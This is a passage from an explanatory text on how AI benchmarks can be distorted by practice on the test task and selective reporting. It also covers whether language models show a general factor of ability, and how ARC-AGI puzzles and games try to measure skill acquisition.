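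Developers can give a model this kind of practice by choosing its training text, even if none of that text contains an actual test question. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. The developer trains a simple program to recognise the top tenth, uses it to score the text, and by default keeps the highest-scoring 10 per cent.

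### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assumed that nobody could reliably detect or prevent training on the test task. They compared this problem with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, more than 2,000 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. In the same way, evaluators could give every model equal practice before the test.

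They tried this with 56 base models, which are models that have learned to predict text but have not yet had further training as assistants. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time developers began to report including question-and-answer material in the first stage of training. The benchmarks were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They fitted this equation to the scores:

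accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, and C is the amount of computation used in training. Below the threshold c, models only guess, and above it their accuracy rises at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models trained with the same amount of computation.

The researchers then trained every model on the same material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The table also includes two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge. ARC Challenge consists of school-level questions and is unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles.

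| Benchmark | Gap before practice (points) | Gap after practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Giving older and newer models equal practice removed more than 90 per cent of the newer models' lead on MMLU and about 97 per cent on GSM8K. The remaining gaps were not statistically significant.

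The researchers also tested whether the method removes an advantage with a known cause. They trained copies of the older models on the practice material, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups had further practice, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Results on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag provide evidence that practice mattered more than leaked answers. Older and newer models did about equally well in the usual format, where the model's answer is the one it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models led only when the researchers listed the possible answers and asked the model to choose one, as in MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. Practice on the multiple-choice questions used for MMLU also removed this lead, so the practice questions did not have to resemble the test questions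 closely.

The newer models' skills could still be real, since training on 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach a model some mathematics. Someone who wants a model for school mathematics should prefer one that has had this training. But the older models could gain the same skill from a relatively small amount of extra training, so the newer models' lead was poor evidence of a better general method of learning. Models that used more computation still scored higher after equal practice.

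### How two models can swap places

Suppose model A would score 50 per cent on a benchmark without practice, and model B would score 60. Practice on similar problems can raise either score by up to 20 points, and every 10,000 problems add half of the remaining gain. A's developer has already trained it on 30,000 such problems, while B has had none. An evaluator then trains each model on 50,000 more.

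| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Without practice | 50 | 60 |
| As released | 67.5 | 60 |
| After 50,000 more problems each | 69.9 | 79.4 |

A has still practised more in total, but this hardly matters because the gains from practice level off, as they do when people retake a test. The evaluator has to provide enough practice, though, because after only 5,000 problems each, A would still lead by 68.2 to 65.9.

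Equal practice can also fail if A's developer had better material. If that material could add as many as 35 points instead of 20, A would score 80.6 on release, and B could never exceed 80 with the evaluator's problems. The 2024 version of *Training on the Test Task* acknowledges that training on a developer's private data could be hard to correct for.

### Rankings across 24 benchmarks

If unequal practice distorts scores, benchmarks should rank models more similarly once every model has had the same practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 trained models.

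They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. *Benchmark^2* (2026) treats values above 0.7 as high consistency and values from 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate.

| | Tested as released | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of models in the same order | 76% | 88% |
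| Variation along one dimension, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variation along one dimension, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and some models' ranks changed greatly. On Natural Questions Open, a question-answering benchmark, Qwen1.5-14B ranked about 50th as released, behind a version of GPT-2 with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters (adjustable numbers). After equal practice, Qwen1.5-14B rose to about 14th and the GPT-2 model fell to about 55th.

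The last two rows of the table show how well a single number can describe a model. The researchers looked for the weighted combination of the 24 scores that captured the most variation between models. It captured 70 per cent of the variation before practice and 86 per cent after equal practice. These figures are high partly because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and size affects almost everything a model does. A group of children aged 5 to 15 would also differ mainly along one dimension. But the same models were tested before and after practice, so the range of sizes cannot explain the increase.

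The extra training might have created the agreement instead of revealing it. To check, the researchers measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. For base models, the ranking on this measure before the extra training agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. For models that had also been trained as assistants, it was only 0.51, perhaps because assistant training tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

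The choice of benchmarks may have favoured agreement, since most were multiple-choice tests and the researchers excluded several on which practice did not work properly. The result also reflects what the models knew beforehand, as the final score in a dynamic test does. It therefore measures what a model can achieve after some training, rather than Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency.

### A lead that survived

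The choice of practice material can strongly affect the results of equal practice. Wang and Heckel trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They therefore developed a method that needs only one solved example. The model practises on that example, then attempts the benchmark's own questions repeatedly without seeing the answers. Training rewards its most frequent answer to each question. On one benchmark, models did almost as well on questions held back from this practice as on those they had practised, so they had not simply adapted to particular questions.

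Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. The published scores of these versions were on average 27 points higher than the base model's. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared. The published scores came from different papers, so differences in test procedures may have contributed to the original gap.

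One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead. It had learned from the output of a stronger model, which Wang and Heckel suggest can produce lasting improvements in reasoning. Some differences between models can therefore remain after equal practice. However, the stronger model's output, like the private data of model A's developer, may also have been better practice material than the evaluators could supply.

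Lack of practice can also hide ability. Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly at first on a benchmark of hospital cases, but after practice were about as accurate as doctors.

### Choosing the best of many versions

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, anyone can enter a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on about 2 million of these contests. They found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of their models privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

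Picking the highest score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points above their true level on average. If the versions differ in quality, the highest scorer is probably also better than most of the others, at least at attracting votes. But that version may not be released to the public.

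Each contest also supplies requests and votes that a developer can use for training. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 models with freely downloadable parameters received less than a third combined. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. New requests from Arena users would not reveal this advantage, for the same reason that GSM1k cannot detect broad practice on school mathematics.

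Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models in the Arena and so has an interest in the rules. The researchers recommended that the organisers publish every score and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Publishing all 27 scores would let readers account for luck.

Competition also rewards developers for preparing their models for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses this with game theory, assuming that each model has a hidden quality and that each developer can spend resources to raise its model's score. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers spend, at least one could do better by changing only its own spending. If the organisers instead give every model the same training before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank by hidden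 quality.

The organisers can do this only if they can train the models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt point out that some companies do not easily allow outsiders to train their models. For those models, outside evaluators have to rely on new or altered questions and on whatever the developers disclose.

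## How evenly AI performance spreads across tasks

After 61 language models had equal practice, their rankings on 24 benchmarks agreed much more closely. Spearman found similar agreement between pupils' rankings in different school subjects and inferred a general factor. Researchers have since applied his method to AI, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a mental test.

### Language models as test-takers

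Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and predicting text, accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in scores. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on text prediction (−0.50), so training that improves one ability may weaken another.

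Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. They chose the tests to represent four human abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. They expected to find four narrower factors beneath the general factor, but found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with knowledge.

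Newer studies have also found a strong general factor, including Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation along the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
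| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These shares are well above the 40 to 50 per cent that Ilić and Gignac give as typical of people. One reason is that models don't get tired, so a benchmark can contain thousands of questions and measure their performance with little error. On the six shortest tests in Ilić and Gignac's study, the average correlation was 0.63, which is lower but still above the human figure.

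The number of factors depends heavily on the method and the choice of tests. Zhu cites another 2026 study that found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to test collections that are not diverse enough.

As a more practical check, Zhu also predicted each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, the plain average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81 per cent, but they did worse than the average under a different family of statistical methods. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between models on these benchmarks, though probably not all.

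Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length. On four benchmarks, the main dimension accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. The second figure means very little, because four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the main one would account for a large share even if the scores were random.

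### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this agreement between benchmarks to place models on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Its formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into 0.5, so a model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope, α, determines how sharply scores rise with capability.

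Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score σ(−1.2), or 23 per cent, and GPT-5 σ(1.95), or 88 per cent.

Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same set of benchmarks. Suppose one was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and the other on the medium one and a hard one. The medium benchmark links their results, and the first model's scores also help show how much harder the medium benchmark is than the easy one. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, so that the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

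The public index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that it uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

The method assumes that one number describes a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true and say they assumed it for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well, as the predictions accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions suggest that developers specialise. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

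Combining many benchmarks offers some protection against training for the test, because a developer that prepares a model for one benchmark will hardly change the model's position on the index. But preparing it for most of the 41 benchmarks will raise its position just as a real improvement in general ability would.

### What remains after the main dimension

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025), Greg Burnham looked for patterns in benchmark scores that a single number can't capture. The main dimension, a weighted sum of the scores, accounted for about half of the variation between models, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. He then looked for a second weighted sum, unrelated to the first, that captured as much of the remaining variation as possible.

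This second dimension was only slightly larger than expected from random data. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer, and negative weights to some vision and advanced mathematics benchmarks. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called it "Claudiness".

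He used it to compare two explanations for the main dimension. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and have to be improved separately, but developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

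Burnham took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on software agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He acknowledged that this evidence is weak. Many scores were missing, and he filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which could create or hide a small pattern. A deep ability could also coexist with some specialisation, as g does in people.

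### Larger budgets raise every score

A general factor can appear even if training on one skill never helps with another. Suppose a model has ten unrelated skills, and every tenfold increase in the training for a skill adds one point to its score. Some developers have much larger budgets than others, so their models get more of every kind of training. If these differences in budget give scores a standard deviation of 1 point, and differences in how developers divide their budgets add a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between any two skills is:

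1² ÷ (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

One dimension would then account for 82 per cent of the variation. Both figures are close to those in Zhu's data, where benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79 and the main dimension accounted for 79 per cent of the variation. But the models in this example have no general ability, and more training in chess would not improve a model's French.

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, because several theories of g predict the same correlations between tests. The problem is worse for AI. Krakauer points out that models are not independent of one another, since developers design each to improve on earlier ones and train them on overlapping text. Developers also know the benchmarks and work to raise their models' scores, whereas few parents raise a child to do well on an intelligence test.

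Progress over time also raises the correlations. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, but warned that any two tests will rank a model from 2019 and one from 2025 in the same order.

Researchers have tried to remove these influences. When Krakauer adjusted scores for release date, the main dimension's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. When Zhu made the same adjustment in an analysis of the variation that benchmarks have in common, the first factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the uncertainty was so wide that the true fall could be zero. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

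A substantial general factor therefore remains, but it does not necessarily reflect one ability, because two models released in the same month can have had very different amounts of training. The adjustments also remove real progress, so they could make a true general ability look weaker than it is.

Krakauer also removed the main dimension and examined what was left. Most of the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interpreted as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the calculation itself produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to the main dimension, removing it forces what is left to sum to almost zero, so the average correlation has to be close to −1/4. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with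 graduate-level science, as did school mathematics with programming.

### Defining AGI by human abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most mental work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make this measurable in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and chose ten abilities to test, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory and speed. Each ability contributes up to 10 per cent of the total score. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which developed from Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised ability.

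By this measure, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60 per cent. Both did worst at storing new long-term memories, an ability that matters a great deal for learning. Listing the abilities separately revealed this weakness, which an average across ordinary benchmarks would have hidden because few of them require a model to remember anything from one day to the next.

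One objection is that "general" has a different meaning in psychology. As Krakauer points out, general intelligence there refers to correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has, and people with low scores show the same correlations as people with high ones. By that standard, the weak models of 2023 already had a general factor, and a high total on the list would not establish one. This is a disagreement about terms, and most people who ask whether AI has reached AGI want to know its level of ability.

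Using human categories for machines is harder to defend. Psychologists derived these categories from how people differ, and models may differ in other ways. Ilić and Gignac expected four categories, but none appeared as a separate factor. The *ADELE technical blog* makes the related point that AI may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further, arguing that a general factor in models has nothing in common with human g. It calls this a theorem, but the supporting formula only lists possible causes, such as correlations in the training data. It also treats eight models' perfect scores on a 50-question knowledge test as a failure of measurement because the odds of this happening by chance are about 1 in 10^120, but that figure assumes the models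 are guessing. Models that know the answers will all get perfect scores, which shows only that the test is too easy to distinguish them.

A list of abilities also can't show how a model acquired them. A developer could train for each of the ten parts separately and reach 100 per cent without the model becoming better at learning anything else.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading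 to the answer.

The conjecture concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It held that if such a function is reversible near every point, meaning that different inputs close to that point give different outputs, then it is reversible everywhere. Fable's function takes three numbers and is reversible near every point, but the inputs (1, −1.5, 6.5), (−1, 1.5, 6.5) and (0, 0, −0.25) all give the same output, (−0.25, 0, 0).

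Anyone who knows some algebra can check this in a few minutes, but finding the function was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. For a function this complicated to pass the close-up test, about 1,300 quantities would normally have to cancel out, but a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 adjustable coefficients. Tao thought it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find such a function.

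A small incident supports the view that the answer was not in the training data. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that, a couple of days after the discovery, Claude was asked what mathematicians had believed beforehand and replied that nobody had found a counterexample.

This is strong evidence against memorisation, and it meets Gignac and Szodorai's requirement of a novel goal. It is weaker evidence about breadth. Mathematics is one of the subjects developers train models on most heavily, so Fable could have combined well-practised methods in a new way, as human mathematicians often do. A single success also doesn't show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

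*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on two kinds of problem in theoretical physics. The models had to derive published results in 63 problems, and work out what would follow from changed theoretical conditions in another 43. Without tools, scores ranged from 49 to 68 per cent on the first kind and from 19 to 74 per cent on the second.

The best model on the changed problems did at least as well as any model did on the published results, which would be surprising if models mainly recalled papers. Some of the others did much worse, so a model that is good at known physics may not be able to work out what happens when the assumptions change.

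The changed problems came with reference solutions, so graders could check the answers. Success on them is useful, but it might come from practice on many other physics problems alone.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also used their method to generate training problems, which raised a smaller model's accuracy on FrontierScience, an OpenAI benchmark, from 61 to 72 per cent. Training on one set of science problems can therefore improve scores on a set written by different people.

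### Tasks without an answer key

Training that rewards good solutions needs a way to score them. Scoring is easy in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as when a scientist chooses a research direction.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement. Experienced researchers scored proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each pair.

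The researchers estimate that human researchers would agree with these choices about 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, or on only about 55 of 92 pairs. Random guessing would average 46, with a standard deviation of nearly 5, and almost all models were statistically close to guessing.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals to find out which research was better, and before their discussions the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, when the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it, which is a more specific weakness than a general lack of judgement.

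Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found similar weaknesses. METR estimates how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. In its original results, that time had doubled every four months. In the update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

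Some evidence suggests that benchmarks also overstate performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares task lengths estimated from the Epoch index with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

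Estimates of task length based on benchmark capability are very sensitive to small errors. In the conversion that Ho and colleagues published, task length is proportional to e^(3.69 × C), so each additional unit of capability (C) multiplies task length by 40. One unit is roughly the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A model whose capability is about one unit lower on real work than on benchmarks could therefore have a task length 40 times shorter than estimated.

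Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Their better results on tasks with checkable answers may partly reflect the tasks rather than the models. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt and can identify a correct answer, it has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. On a question of judgement, it can't identify the best of its 500 answers, so the same ability would look far stronger in mathematics.

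### A general ability with gaps, or very wide training

On one reading of these results, models have a general ability to learn and reason that does not yet show in every kind of task. People are uneven too, and a brilliant physicist may be a poor judge of research in another field. Solving a famous open problem would then be evidence of an ability that also helps with other tasks, while judgement would lag because models get little feedback on it.

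The other reading is that developers have trained models on a very wide range of tasks whose results computers can check, and that the models perform well on those and similar tasks but poorly elsewhere. The models would then have thousands of skills, many of which apply to new problems within their own field. A general factor would appear because the best-funded developers train for everything.

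| Situation | General ability with gaps | Very wide training |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual test for which nobody trained | Models that lead on other tests also lead here | Leading models have little advantage |
| Extra training in mathematics alone | Helps with very different work | Helps mainly with mathematics and similar subjects |
| Tasks that need judgement | Improve as models improve elsewhere | Stay weak until developers find a way to train for them |
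| Adding a new field of work | Takes less training each time | Takes about as much training as the last one |

The results on *TASTE* fit the second reading better. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on tests of practical computer work but scored near chance on *TASTE*. However, a test with 92 questions and disputed answers would correlate weakly with any other test. If models improve at judging research over the next few years without special training for it, this evidence will count for much less.

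Epoch AI notes that developers invest heavily in specialised training data for particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if training in one field reliably improved performance in all the others. But they might also invest in this data because training on it improves performance in other fields too.

Even if the second reading is right, progress need not slow down. Burnham thinks developers could keep adding tasks to the training data as long as they have the money, though they would have to pay for each improvement separately. Users might hardly notice the difference until they needed something that no developer had thought of.

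The most direct way to tell general learning ability apart from the effects of intensive training is a training experiment, as it is with people. A developer could give extra mathematics training to one copy of a model and not to another, then compare them on tasks as unlike mathematics as possible. *PHYRD* trains models on science problems but reports improvement only on another science benchmark, which is fairly near transfer.

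For the unusual test in the first row of the table, Burnham proposed finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something odd and checking whether it correlates with the main dimension. Such a test is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Tests that the best models fail also attract more attention than tests on which they succeed, so the best-known examples may make models look less general than they are.

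## Puzzles built to measure learning: the ARC-AGI series

François Chollet tried to build a test that would be unfamiliar to every system that took it. In 2019, he published a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two harder versions. AI systems did badly on each version at first and later did very well. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better learning and how much from practice on this kind of puzzle.

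### Grids with a hidden rule

In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every blue square falls until it lands on something, or that the largest shape turns red.

Every puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't succeed by remembering the answers to other puzzles. Solving them takes only a basic understanding of objects and space, so a model that has read millions of books should have no advantage over one that hasn't. The organisers calculate official scores on private puzzles (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If all solvers start with about the same relevant knowledge and see the same few examples, differences in their scores should reflect how well they learn.

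### Scores on the first two versions

Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 between 2020 and 2024, although they improved greatly on other benchmarks. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024).

Programs written specially for the puzzles did better. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20 per cent by trying huge numbers of combinations of ready-made operations until one fitted the examples. During the 2024 contest the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2024). The breakthrough that year was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters during the test, for instance by training on a puzzle's own examples before answering.

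In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent when given 172 times as much computation. Chollet said that no earlier GPT model had shown such an ability to adapt to new tasks. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, so some of the score may have come from practice with the format. Testing a copy of o3 without that training would have shown how much the practice contributed.

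ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds to solve a puzzle, compared with 30 in the earlier version. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winning team had trained a fairly small language model on artificial puzzles and also used test-time training.

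The foundation announced the results of the next contest on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles and that four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same score for Chen.

Contest entries are systems built for these puzzles. Chen's result proves that a computer can solve nearly all of them offline, but it is no evidence that the same system could learn anything else. High scores from general-purpose models would be better evidence of general learning ability, as long as their developers had not also prepared them for the puzzles.

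### A model that knew the colour code

A language model receives each grid as rows of digits, each standing for a colour. When the organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, their instructions did not mention ARC-AGI or explain the digits. The model's reasoning nevertheless used the puzzles' colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The organisers concluded that its training data contained a lot of ARC material.

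This is good evidence of exposure, but it does not show how much the exposure raised Gemini's score. The first puzzles have been public since 2019, and a model could learn the colour code from web pages about them even if its developer never drilled it on puzzles. The organisers believe leading models were trained extensively on this kind of puzzle, "either incidentally or intentionally".

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could produce the practice material. A model generates new puzzles and tries to solve them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process with the improved model. This can produce millions of puzzles.

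Keeping the test puzzles secret offers little protection against such training. Suppose every puzzle combined three of 100 basic operations, which gives 161,700 possible combinations. A developer who generated a million puzzles at random would cover each combination about six times on average and miss about 0.2 per cent of them. The secret puzzles would still be new to a model trained on this set, but the model would have practised nearly all the combinations they use.

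A model that has already practised a rule does not have to learn it during the test, which is a problem for ARC because its puzzles are supposed to measure learning. Learning everything the test could contain would not be a problem in Koretz's vocabulary example, because an applicant who has learned the whole dictionary has a large vocabulary. Real ARC puzzles do not come from a list of 100 operations, so practice would cover them less completely. The organisers decided that future private tasks would have to differ in kind from the public ones.

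### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of 135 short games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The organisers tell an AI model only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win and how to send its moves.

A player might discover that one key moves a small block, that the block changes colour when it touches a certain shape, and that the level ends when a block of the right colour reaches a gap in the wall. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned so far. Because players have to use moves to find out how a game works, the number of moves they make gives some indication of how quickly they learn.

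The designers left out numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go". As a practical test, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. Chollet's formula also compares the lengths of programs.

Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work in different ways, so practicing on imitations of the public games should help less.

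The organisers distinguish two kinds of overfitting, meaning preparation that raises the score without making a system better at anything else. Task-specific overfitting is preparation for particular games. To demonstrate it, they released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, such as training on thousands of imitations or giving the system strategies suited to them. Testing on private games prevents task-specific overfitting but only makes domain-specific overfitting harder.

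### Counting moves

The score for a level is:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI system used and h is the human baseline, an action count based on people playing the game for the first time. A system that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1 per cent for that level, so blind searching earns very little. A level the system does not complete scores zero. The organisers limit the credit for beating the baseline so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result.

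The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a system plays a game with five levels. It matches the human baseline on the first two, needs twice as many actions on the next two and fails the last:

| Level | h ÷ a | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
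| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | Failed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The system completed four of the five levels, but its total is 4.75 out of a possible 15, or 32 per cent. A system can therefore complete most levels and still get a low score. The final result is the average score across all the games.

The organisers changed the human baseline soon after launch. At first h was the number of actions used by the second-best player on each level. They replaced this with the median among those who completed the level because a single lucky choice could decide who came second, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the median player 30, a system that needed 40 would score 56 per cent on the level instead of 25. ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a percentage point, but AI systems scored close to zero at the time. The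 change makes a much larger difference to a system that plays almost as efficiently as people do.

### What people score

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans score 100 per cent, meaning that at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. A typical person does much worse. In ARC Prize's published data for the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one of the games completed it, but only two of 14 completed another. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48 per cent.

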